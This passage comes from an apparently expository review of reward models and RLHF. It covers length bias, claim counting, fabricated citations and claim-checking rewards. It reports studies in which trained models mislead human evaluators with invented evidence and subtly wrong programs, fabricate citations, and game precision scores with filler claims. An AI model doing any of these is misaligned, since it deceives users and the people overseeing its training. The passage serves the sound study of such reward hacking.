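| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |

DeBERTa couldn't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones when they were of similar length. It appeared to do well with the long solutions only because the correct ones were longer than the wrong ones. The four newer reward models could identify correct solutions, but were less accurate when those solutions were long. The AllenAI model's accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, so it often scored a short wrong solution above a long correct one.

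Some reward models are biased toward longer answers and others toward shorter ones. Fein and colleagues attribute the bias toward shorter answers to overcorrection in the newer models' training data. The bias can also depend on the task. The Skywork Llama model penalized long maths solutions, but its scores had a positive correlation of 0.27 with length on questions about many subjects. The longer answers to those questions may have been better, or the model may give higher scores to longer answers when the extra length adds new information.

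Fein and colleagues' correction works on the numbers inside the reward model. Before a reward model gives a score, it represents the answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers averaged these lists over long correct solutions and over short correct solutions, and subtracted one average from the other. After they scaled the result to length 1, it gave a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They then removed that direction from every answer:

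corrected h = h − (p · h)p

Here p · h measures how far the answer's numbers point in the verbosity direction. The reward model computes its score from the corrected numbers, so that direction no longer affects the score. This can remove either a preference for length or a dislike of it, without retraining.

The correction barely changed the four newer models' accuracy on short solutions, but it significantly improved accuracy on long ones for three of them. DeBERTa's accuracy stayed close to chance at both lengths. On RewardBench 2, a general test of reward models, average accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 solutions to new maths problems, the share of correct picks rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

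A wordy maths solution is different from an answer with many factual claims. Suppose the problem asks how many eggs there are in three boxes of 12. A short solution multiplies 3 by 12 and gets 36. A long one might explain that each box holds the same number, why that calls for multiplication, and how to multiply. Nearly everything in the long solution restates the problem or follows from it, so a reader can check it using only the problem and arithmetic. In a biography, each added date or award is a separate claim that could be false, and checking it requires outside evidence. A reward model could penalize 300 words of repeated explanation and still reward 15 new facts, true or not.

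The experiment also lengthened only the correct solutions. Fein and colleagues didn't test whether a long wrong solution beats a short correct one, which would be a closer test of whether extra material can hide an error.

### AI judges and padding

Newer AI judges also tend to penalise padding. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested judges on 500 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo had padded either the clearer answer or the less clear one, and the researchers told every judge to ignore length.

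GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest judge, favored padded answers, but the five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, marked them down. When the researchers padded the better answer, all five changed at least five more verdicts per 100 than when the researchers repeated the question unchanged, which met the study's threshold for bias.

Earlier versions of this test padded only the worse answer. A judge that scores padded answers lower will then choose the better answer even more often, so it looks unbiased. The penalty shows only when the better answer is padded. Even then, the penalty isn't always a mistake, because padding can make a clear answer less clear than the other one.

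Lukassen and colleagues also tested eight typed decision models, a new kind of judge that returns a probability for each option without writing any text. Only three met the threshold for bias when the researchers padded the better answer. When they broke the reasoning in that answer instead, the typical model's probability for it fell by 0.83. The broken reasoning could be detected from the text alone, but the test doesn't cover false facts that a judge would need to look up.

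Results for AI judges from 2024 and 2025 are more mixed. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of them on 50 pairs of answers in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but supposedly no better. The bias score is the share of verdicts favoring the longer answer minus the share favoring the shorter one.

| Judge | Length bias score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
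| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

With only 50 pairs, the small negative scores could be due to chance. In 25 other pairs, one answer had its end cut off, which removed useful content. Each of the five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time, including the judges that hadn't favoured longer answers in the first test.

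The result also depends on what the researchers add. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) used the same harmless text as padding every time and found a bias score of 0.547 for the smallest judge and about 0.13 for the strongest ones. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found that none of 21 judges scored above 0.010 on a standard set of chatbot conversations, but cautions that other tasks or instructions might give different results.

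A judge that ignores stock padding may still reward extra content. In Hou and colleagues' analysis of scientific answers, all four open judges rewarded extra content, which was real additional information rather than mostly extra words. If judges are learning to ignore empty words, adding claims may become a more reliable way to win than adding length.

### Tests on factual questions

A small example in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) comes close to measuring how one extra claim changes a reward model's score. A reward model based on Qwen3 32B scored several answers to a question about the capital of Italy, and the one-word answer "Rome" scored highest. Adding the true claim that people call it the Eternal City lowered the score at first, and the score only partly recovered by the end of the answer. Adding that people call it the City of Love, a nickname for Paris, also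 lowered the score.

In this example, neither the true filler nor the false claim raised the score, so adding claims didn't fool the reward model. But this is one very easy question with a one-word answer, and the reward model was specially trained to make its scores for unfinished answers consistent with its final scores. People who ask for an explanation usually want more than one word, and a reward model that has learned this may give more credit for extra claims. Researchers could run the same test on thousands of open questions without hiring raters, because a reward model can score each version.

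Reward models can also miss an error in a longer text. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, planted a single factual or safety error at different points in answers of different lengths. The error's position affected how often the models detected it. The answer's length also affected detection by models that write out their verdicts, but it had less effect on reward models that output only a score.

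That gives the score-only models an advantage over human raters who have time for only a few checks. But a reward model may recognize an error and still penalize it too little. It could take off 0.1 points for a false claim and add 0.3 for the extra detail around it, raising the answer's score by 0.2.

The main part of Huang and colleagues' benchmark can't settle this either. In it, models pick the best of four answers to open questions. The correct answers averaged 1,463 tokens (words or parts of words) and the others 1,013, so a reward model that favored longer answers would have an advantage. Two AI models also supplied the answer key, and they may have favored detail themselves. Huang and colleagues reply that detailed answers to such questions often do contain more useful information. This is plausible, but their data can't distinguish it from a bias toward length or detail.

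Reward models, like people, also tend to score answers lower when they admit uncertainty. Fein and colleagues added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure" to answers on four sets of questions, including general knowledge. Overall, all five reward models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase than with it. Adding the phrase to correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing them over wrong ones by about 23 percentage points on average. Answers that admit uncertainty often make fewer claims, so in ordinary data this bias could look like a preference for more claims.

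Some developers make judging easier by giving the judge the correct answer and asking only whether the model's answer matches it. Even then, *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weaker judges may accept very long wrong answers as correct, which would train the model to write them. Checking each claim separately would make this mistake less likely, but it doesn't remove the incentive to add claims. Amatya and colleagues found that one reward based on the number of supported claims rose as an answer included more true but off-topic claims.

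## What a model learns when it is trained on these scores

In the example of the 100 pairs, the fuller answers scored only 0.24 points higher, because raters chose them 56% of the time. Training a model on the reward model's scores can turn this slight preference into a strong habit of writing fuller answers.

### How training enlarges a small lead

The best policy, given the penalty for drifting from the starting model, has a simple formula:

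trained(y) ∝ start(y) × exp(r(y) / β)

Here, start(y) is the probability that the model gives answer y before this stage, trained(y) is that probability afterwards, and r(y) is the reward model's score. The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", because the right-hand side must be rescaled so that the probabilities of all possible answers add up to 1. A large beta (β) makes the penalty strong and keeps the model close to where it started, while a small beta lets the model concentrate probability on the highest-scoring answers.

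When a model has only two answers to choose from, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by exp(gap / β), where the gap is the difference in their scores. The table shows the effect of a gap of 0.24 at different values of β, assuming the starting model gives the fuller answer and the short one equally often. The gap comes from an invented example, so the numbers are only an illustration.

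| Beta | Odds of the fuller answer | Share of answers that are fuller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 56% |
| 0.5 | 1.6 to 1 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |
| 0.04 | 400 to 1 | 99.8% |

With a beta of 1, the trained model gives the fuller answer exactly as often as raters chose it. With any smaller beta, the model exaggerates their preference.

We can't compare betas between projects without knowing how far apart the scores are. Lamparth and colleagues point out that multiplying every score by a number has the same effect as dividing beta by that number. If another reward model ranked answers in the same order but with scores twice as far apart, the gap would be 0.48, and a beta of 0.1 would give odds of about 120 to 1. A test that records only which of two answers scores higher therefore can't show how strongly training would favour the higher-scoring one.

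Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the formula makes a behaviour more common. They studied chatbots that agree with a user's mistaken belief, but their proof covers any feature of an answer, including a high number of claims. Training makes a feature more common if the average of exp(r/β) is larger over the starting model's answers that have the feature than over those that don't.

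This can happen even when answers with the feature score worse on average. Suppose 95% of the fuller answers score 0.1 points below the short ones, and the other 5% score 0.5 points above them, so the fuller answers are 0.07 points worse on average. With a beta of 0.1, the high-scoring 5% get a weight of exp(5), or about 150, and fuller answers become more common overall. With a beta of 1, they would become slightly rarer. A reward model that usually gives long answers low scores could still train a model to write them if it overrates one particular kind.

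The result also depends on how often the starting model writes fuller answers. If only 1% of its answers were fuller, multiplying the odds by 11 would raise their share to about 10%. If none were, the share would stay at zero under this formula.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction on agreement with false beliefs. For roughly 30% to 40% of questions, reward models gave agreeing answers a higher average score than answers that corrected the user. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As they drew more answers, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreement scored higher, and less often on the rest. So the direction of the bias in the scores predicted how the behaviour changed. Nobody has run the same test on the number of claims.

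The formula describes an ideal that real training only approaches, because developers stop early and the model learns only from the answers it generates during training.

### Training for length

The clearest early demonstration was about length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) applied RLHF to small Llama models using three sets of preferences. WebGPT contained human raters' choices between answers to general questions. Stack contained technical answers ranked by upvotes. RLCD contained conversations in which a language model wrote one answer when told to be good and another when told to be bad.

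Training made the answers longer in all three cases and raised their scores. To find out how much of the gain came from length, the researchers sorted answers into groups of nearly equal length (20 tokens wide) and compared scores within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

This reward is highest when the answer has exactly the target length, and it takes no account of what the answer contains.

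| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before training | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after training | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of score gain that remained at equal length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

On WebGPT, the only one of the three datasets with human raters, almost all of the improvement in score came from writing longer answers. The length-only reward achieved about the same win rates as the learned reward models on every dataset. However, AI judges decided these win rates and may have favoured long answers themselves.

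A bias toward longer answers can't fully explain these results. With the length-only reward, the WebGPT model's answers grew only from 100 to 118 tokens and won 56% of the time. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the model before this training, the answers averaged 141 tokens but won 48% of the time. They suspect that the penalty for drifting from the original model stopped it from padding with repetition, so it had to become more descriptive to gain length. If they are right, rewarding length alone also taught the model to add content. They didn't count claims, so we can't tell how much of that content was checkable or true.

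In the same experiment, tripling beta from 0.04 to 0.12 cut the average WebGPT answer from 230 tokens to 120, as expected from the formula. It made almost no difference on the other two datasets.

These were small models from 2023, and some of today's reward models penalize length. Training a policy on one that does would not reward the same habit, but the policy could still learn to fit more claims into the same number of words.

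### More true claims and more false ones

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) counted claims. Before proposing their own training method, they measured how ordinary training affected the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, a large open model of the time. They first trained it to imitate 3,200 answers written by people. Then they had the resulting model score its own answers to further prompts, and used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train it to prefer the high-scoring ones. DPO trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without reinforcement learning.

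The table shows the average results for each answer on three sets of factual requests. Alpaca and FAVA contain questions on many subjects.

| Requests | Stage | True claims | False claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | After imitation | 21.1 | 26.8 | 44.7% |
| | After preference training | 24.6 | 35.0 | 42.3% |
| Alpaca | After imitation | 16.7 | 29.0 | 38.6% |
| | After preference training | 22.9 | 34.6 | 41.6% |
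| FAVA | After imitation | 21.2 | 25.8 | 54.4% |
| | After preference training | 28.1 | 26.8 | 52.9% |

Preference training increased the number of both true and false claims on all three sets. It also made answers longer, by 22% for the biographies and by more than 60% for the other two sets. Precision, the share of claims that are true, hardly changed.

The extra claims probably made answers better for readers on FAVA but worse on biographies. The average answer gained 6.9 true claims and 1.0 false one on FAVA, compared with 3.5 true and 8.2 false on biographies. GPT-4 Turbo, judging answers to a general set of instructions, preferred the model after preference training 73% of the time.

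The earlier imitation stage did more damage to the biographies' accuracy. The original model, guided by a few examples in its prompt, had a precision of 53.1%, with 13.5 false claims per biography. Training it to imitate human answers roughly doubled the number of false claims, before any training on preferences. Lin and colleagues attribute the increase to human answers that contained facts the model didn't know, which taught it to state such facts whether or not it knew them.

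A pilot experiment with a smaller Llama model supports this explanation. The researchers paired biographies that the model had written with the help of retrieved documents against ones it had written from memory, and always marked the first kind as the winner. The winners had more true claims than the losers (18.6 against 14.4), fewer false ones (15.9 against 22.0), and slightly fewer claims in total. A judge who wasn't fooled at all would have chosen much the same winners. Yet after training on these pairs, the model made 34.9 false claims per biography, up from 23.7, and its precision fell from 35.7% to 23.5%.

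The model had apparently learned to write as if it had looked up the facts, which it had no way to do. This suggests that better raters might not solve the problem. Accurate labels reward true claims, but a model can learn from them only what it is capable of doing, and it is easier to make a specific claim than to know whether it is true.

The main experiment used preferences from the model itself, so it doesn't directly test human feedback. Meta's chat version of the same model, trained on private data, had even lower precision on biographies, at 33.2%, with an average of 43.6 false claims per biography. But Meta's training differed in too many ways for us to attribute this to raters' choices.

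### Whether models learn to convince raters

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training makes wrong answers harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known right answers.

In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The wrong answer was the one that had tempted the most people. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on this task twice, each time with a different reward model. One reward model was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots.

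The second task was to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's tests, 34 on average. People in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded a program for passing the two easiest ones.

They then hired 35 people on the freelance site Upwork, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, to judge the arguments. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per argument, with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes per program, which they could run. They earned more when they were right. They saw answers to 250 questions per task, from both before and after training, and didn't know which was which.

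| | Questions, reward from judged arguments | Questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval, in points | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before → after | 43% → 59% | 41% → 48% | 31% → 46% |
| Wrong answers approved, before → after | 41% → 65% | 47% → 70% | 30% → 48% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but correctness barely improved. Evaluators did worse than chance when they judged answers from the model trained with the first reward model. They took as much care as before. They used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

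Comments from the evaluators help explain what changed. The model invented evidence both before and after training, but the evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant before training and more convincing afterwards. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations full of names, years and sums of money, and an evaluator agreed with the answer because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model also picked out real sentences from the passage that seemed to support a wrong answer, and it contradicted itself less. Its wrong programs passed the tests evaluators wrote and were harder to read.

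The publishing example seems to show the effect of making more claims, since a hurried reader has to check or accept each invented figure. But Wen and colleagues didn't count claims, and a consistent argument can persuade without containing more of them.

### The dispute over that experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in this work's code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). During training, the model saw only the beginning of each passage, and the reward model didn't see the passage at all. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognize it, so the main thing left to learn was persuasion. In the programming task, the code cut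 short about a third of the problem descriptions.

When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original set-up, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full passage, switched to the newer Llama 3.1, had it reason before answering, and rewrote the reward model's instructions. With the new set-up, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%.

Changing the model was part of the reason. When they kept Llama 3.1 and the new instructions but removed the full passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance instead of falling. By their definition, reward hacking had already disappeared, because the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. But a model can still mislead people without losing accuracy if it guesses and argues well for its guess.

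The original researchers replied that the limits on information were deliberate. They argued that raters with a few minutes can't check a long article either, and that many companies lack the computing power to train on long texts. They said they had never told the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They also accepted that people could disagree about where to draw the line between intended and unintended deception. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presented its training as standard and didn't mention these limits.

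The reply is partly convincing. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes, so the evaluators couldn't have read the whole passage in three minutes. When someone asks a chatbot a factual question, the reward model usually scores the answer without looking anything up, much like a reward model that can't see the passage. Hiding the passage from the model that has to answer is harder to defend, because no developer would want to train on questions that are mostly unanswerable.

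Evaluators did approve more wrong answers after this training, and nobody has repeated that part of the study. But the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect no longer holds, at least for the questions about passages. The effects in the table are probably larger than better-run training would produce. The programming result is more reliable because most of the problem descriptions were complete, but Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun it or the version with the other reward model. They don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

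The two experiments suggest that the effect of training depends heavily on access to evidence. Training produced more convincing errors when neither the model nor the reward model had the evidence, and more correct answers when both had it. The experiments also differed in other ways, but restoring the full passages was the only change between the last two runs with Llama 3.1, and it raised accuracy from near chance to above 70%.

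*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that unverified claims became more common after RLHF on all three of its benchmarks, as did paltering, the use of true statements to give a false impression. Both rose by more than 55% on one benchmark but by less than 10% on the other two, so the effect depends heavily on the task.

### Fabricated citations

Fake citations are convenient to study because they look as good as real ones until somebody tries to find the source. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) compared open models at successive stages of training, using 900 questions about US federal case law, medicine and other academic research. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source.

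The main analysis covered three model families (two sizes of Tülu 3, and OLMo 2). Each family included a base model, trained only to continue text, and versions taken after imitation training, after preference training and at the final stage. On questions with obscure sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% for the base models to 56.7% for the final ones.

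Part of this rise comes from the models citing more often, since an answer without a citation can't contain a fabricated one. Base models gave a citation in 5% to 21% of their answers, compared with 76% to 84% for the final models.

The timing is also a problem for any explanation based on preferences. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were 10 times as high after imitation training and 17 times as high both after preference training and at the end. Most of the increase happened before any preference training. Raters' choices could have contributed to that earlier increase only indirectly, for instance if some of the example answers used in imitation training came from chatbots already trained with RLHF.

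Naboulsi also varied the prompt but kept the models the same. One version asked for at least two citations. Another asked for a thorough answer of similar length without mentioning sources, to check whether the models fabricated more simply because they wrote more.

| Prompt | Answers with a fabricated citation, models after training |
|---|---|
| Question only | 34% |
| Question, with a request for a long answer | 45% |
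| Question, with a request for citations | 74% |

Asking for longer answers raised fabrication by 11 points, and asking for citations raised it by about 40. Naboulsi found that the automatic checker had accepted too many citations as real and corrected for this. The gap between the two requests is 28 points with the correction and 13 without it, and it is clear either way. Few other results separate the length of an answer from the quantity of something in it.

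The request mainly raised the number of citations per answer, from 0.9 to 1.5 across all models, and hardly changed how many answers contained any. An answer counts as fabricated if any of its citations is fake, so the extra citations alone would raise the fabrication rate, just as an answer with 20 claims is more likely to contain an error than one with 5. In a later analysis with 15 models, holding the number of citations fixed removed much, but not all, of the difference between how trained and base models responded to the request.

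To test whether a careless judge would reward this behaviour, Naboulsi built a simple preference model that used only surface features: how many citations an answer had, how they were formatted, and whether the cited authors and journals sounded plausible. It did not check whether the sources existed. It preferred the final OLMo 2 model's answers to the base model's 86% of the time. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. The preference was almost entirely for more citations, and convincing names added very little. The result shows that a crude reward could favour fabrication, but not that a real one did, because no developer used this preference model to train these chatbots.

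Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered a more specific prediction. If models fabricate citations because fabrication is rewarded, it should rise fastest for obscure sources, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. Instead, fabrication rose about as fast for well-known sources, and in the analysis with 15 models it rose slightly faster for them. The first analysis had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so finding none was weak evidence against the prediction. The larger analysis had an 83% chance, so its failure to find the effect is stronger evidence.

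The rates are approximate. An AI judge checked most of the citations to decide whether they were real, and in a hand-checked sample, about a fifth of those it called fabricated were genuine. Its verdicts also became harsher partway through the study. These problems are too small to explain a rise from 5% to 57%, but the 57% figure could be far from the true rate.

Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, which seems right. Instruction-following could explain the made-up citations instead. Training teaches models to do what people ask, and a model that tries to supply sources without being able to look them up will make some up, even if no reward ever favoured citations.

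### An experiment on the reward itself

Separating the two explanations requires changing the reward during training, as Naboulsi says. An experimenter could take one model after imitation training and train two copies of it on the same questions, none of which ask for sources. The first copy would receive ordinary scores. For the second, the experimenter would delete all citations from each answer before the reward model saw it, so citing could not affect the score. Both copies would get the same practice in following instructions. The experimenter would then test them on new questions, with and without a request for sources.

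| | If the reward for citing causes fabrication | If instruction-following causes it |
|---|---|---|
| Copy trained on ordinary scores | Fabricates more than before | Fabricates more when asked for sources |
| Copy trained with citations deleted | Little change | Fabricates more when asked for sources |

The experimenter would need to record both the share of citations that are fake and the share of answers containing a fake citation, because a copy that simply cites less will have fewer such answers. Most of the rise happened during imitation training, so a second pair of models should learn from example answers with and without citations.

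The same approach would work for claims. Researchers could train one reward model on ordinary preference pairs and another on pairs in which both answers make the same number of claims. If a policy trained with the first reward model made more false claims than a policy trained with the second, the preference for more claims would be the likely cause.

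## Rewards that check each claim and count the true ones

A developer can check each claim in an answer and base the reward on the results, instead of predicting which answer raters would choose. A plausible falsehood should then add less to the reward than a true claim. The developer still has to decide how much each additional true claim should add, and whether to count true claims that have nothing to do with the question.

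### From an answer to a score

Claim checking usually has four steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims.
2. A program searches Wikipedia or the web for evidence about each claim.
3. A language model reads the evidence and labels each claim as supported or unsupported.
4. A formula combines the labels into one score.

As before, S is the number of supported claims, T the total and K the target number, so precision is S/T and recall is S/K, capped at 1. A measure called F1@K combines the two:

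F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1@K is low if either precision or recall is low, and zero if no claims are supported.

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid people to check model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. This cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's score with an error of less than 2%. FActScore measures precision, not recall. The human checkers could also label a claim irrelevant, which lowered the model's score as much as an unsupported claim did.

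SAFE, released in 2024, searches Google instead of Wikipedia. It rewrites claims that make no sense on their own, such as "his film credits include The Game", and discards irrelevant ones. It also uses F1@K, where K is the target number of claims, so very short answers no longer score well. *HalluLens* (2025) reports that Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 on F1@64. Scores depend heavily on K, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell from 95.0 at K = 64 to 66.4 at K = 178.

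Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, criticized SAFE for extracting too many claims. From one passage, SAFE extracted the claims that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best, and that it is one of the best in the world. VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could check. It also drops SAFE's relevance check, which had removed some checkable claims. Human judges preferred VeriScore's lists of claims to SAFE's 93% of the time. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses VeriScore, with GPT-5 checking the claims.

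An unsupported claim may still be true. When people checked 320 claims for Song and colleagues, the search results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left the rest undecided. VeriScore counts undecided claims as unsupported, so it penalizes a true but obscure claim as much as a false one.

### What another claim is worth

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses S/(1 + T) as the main part of a reward. The 1 prevents division by zero when an answer makes no claims, but it also gives longer answers a slight advantage. The table compares two answers, assuming the checker makes no mistakes.

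| Answer | Precision | S/(1 + T) | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 claims, all true | 100% | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 20 claims, 4 false | 80% | 0.76 | 0.80 |

Precision favours the short answer, S/(1 + T) puts the two almost level, and F1@20 strongly favours the long one.

The long answer has 13 more true claims and four more false ones, so it is better only if a false claim does less than 3.25 times as much harm as a true claim does good. If only five of the 13 extra true claims help answer the question, the limit falls to 1.25.

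Each formula also determines how sure a model should be before adding a claim. Adding a claim raises the expected value of S/(1 + T) if the claim's chance of being true is higher than the current score. An answer with three claims, all true, scores 0.75, so the model should add a fourth only if it is more than 75% sure of it. With F1@K, the threshold is half the current score until the answer reaches K supported claims. For the same answer and a K of 20, the threshold is 13%, so F1@20 encourages a model with a short answer to guess.

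| Claim added to the three true ones | Change in S/(1 + T) | Change in F1@20 |
|---|---|---|
| True and useful | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| True but filler | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| False | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Neither formula rewards a false claim that the checker catches, though F1@20 barely penalizes it. But both reward true filler as much as useful information. Precision has a similar problem, since adding a true filler claim to the 20-claim answer would raise it from 80% to 81%.

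### Obvious and repeated claims

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, showed how far filler can raise precision. They trained models to write biographies that were full of obvious statements, such as that a footballer plays football, or that repeated one safe fact in different words. They scored the biographies using FActScore, with and without their own filter.

| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with filter |
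|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral 7B, obvious claims | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral 7B, repeated claims | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, obvious claims | 82.2% | 0.7% |

GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, easily beat Mistral's ordinary biographies by stating the obvious. SAFE's precision score was also easy to inflate.

In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the supported claims in some biographies, then added obvious or repeated sentences. With enough of these sentences, the corrupted biographies scored higher than the originals.

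The filter, called Core, gives each claim a weight:

weight = −ln P(claim | obvious facts)

The obvious facts are ones that hold for almost any subject, such as that the person exists. A claim that is 99% likely given those facts has a weight of 0.01, while one that is 1% likely has a weight of 4.6. Core chooses the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim implies another. Only the chosen claims count towards precision. With the filter, the corrupted biographies never scored higher than the originals. *DnDScore* (2024) also recommends removing duplicate claims before scoring.

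Filler is harder to remove when it is specific. An answer about why the Eiffel Tower grows in summer might add that the 1889 World's Fair marked the centenary of the French Revolution. That claim is irrelevant, but it is neither obvious nor repeated, so Core's basic weights would keep it. Core can also include a yes-or-no judgement of relevance, but then the score depends on a language model judging relevance correctly.

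### Adding detail and relevance to the reward

Chen and colleagues tried to stop a model from gaming precision by adding two terms to the reward:

reward = S/(1 + T) + λ × ln(1 + S) + μ × win

The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims. In the third term, "win" is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The researchers meant this term to reward relevance and overall quality. The settings λ and μ control how much these two terms count.

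They trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with different versions of this reward. To make that practical, they cut VeriScore's checking time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds. The table shows average results over six sets of factual questions. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
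|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Every version greatly improved precision and raised the number of supported claims. The number of unsupported claims fell, whereas ordinary preference training had increased both true and false claims in Lin and colleagues' experiment.

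The win rates suggest that some of the new claims were filler. When rewarded only for precision and detail, the model had the highest share of accurate claims but won only 37% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues found that it had added general statements that had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, they asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then gave a long and accurate account of immigration law.

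The detail term may not have caused all of the difference between the second and third rows. At λ = 0.01, going from 30 to 38 supported claims adds only about 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds about 0.05. Random variation between training runs could explain part of the difference between the rows.

Adding the relevance term raised the win rate above 50% and kept most of the improvement in precision. When the researchers increased λ to 0.1, supported claims rose to 44 but the win rate fell below 50% again.

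GPT-4o's preferences in these comparisons were a poor guide to accuracy, though it didn't simply prefer the answers with more claims. It preferred QwQ 32B, a reasoning model, to a similar model without reasoning 68% of the time. QwQ made about five more supported claims per answer, but its precision was 38%, compared with 51% for the other model. The experiment had no human judges, so we don't know whether people would prefer the answers from the model trained with the relevance term.

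### Rewarding the number of claims

*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) started with a much stricter reward. An answer earned 1 point if the evidence supported every claim, and 0 otherwise. An AI judge could subtract up to 0.2 points for giving too little information, and another 0.2 for formatting errors such as garbled text.

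This strongly encourages short answers. In the earlier example with 90% accuracy per claim, a five-claim answer was entirely true 59% of the time and a 20-claim answer was entirely true 12% of the time. The short answer would therefore score higher on average, even if it lost the full 0.2 points for lack of information.

The trained models did make fewer claims. The table shows the results for Qwen3 4B, with true and false claims calculated from the average number of claims and their accuracy.

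| Questions | Stage | Claims | Accuracy per claim | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Before | 16.6 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 11.8 |
| | After | 8.0 | 75.7% | 6.1 | 1.9 |
| LongFact | Before | 22.6 | 89.9% | 20.3 | 2.3 |
| | After | 14.7 | 97.3% | 14.3 | 0.4 |

The biographies clearly improved, partly because the model learned to decline to write about 30% of them. On LongFact, a set of questions on many subjects, the average answer lost about six true claims and two false ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm the false claims would have done.

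To encourage fuller answers, Wang and colleagues tried a reward based on the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. The model made more claims, but on all three sets of long-form questions its accuracy was the lowest of the methods they compared.

The ratio counts every claim, true or not. Once an answer contains one false claim, it has lost the all-or-nothing accuracy reward, so a model can add more false claims to raise the ratio without losing any more reward for accuracy. Chen and colleagues' detail term avoids this problem because it counts only supported claims, and each unsupported claim lowers their precision term.

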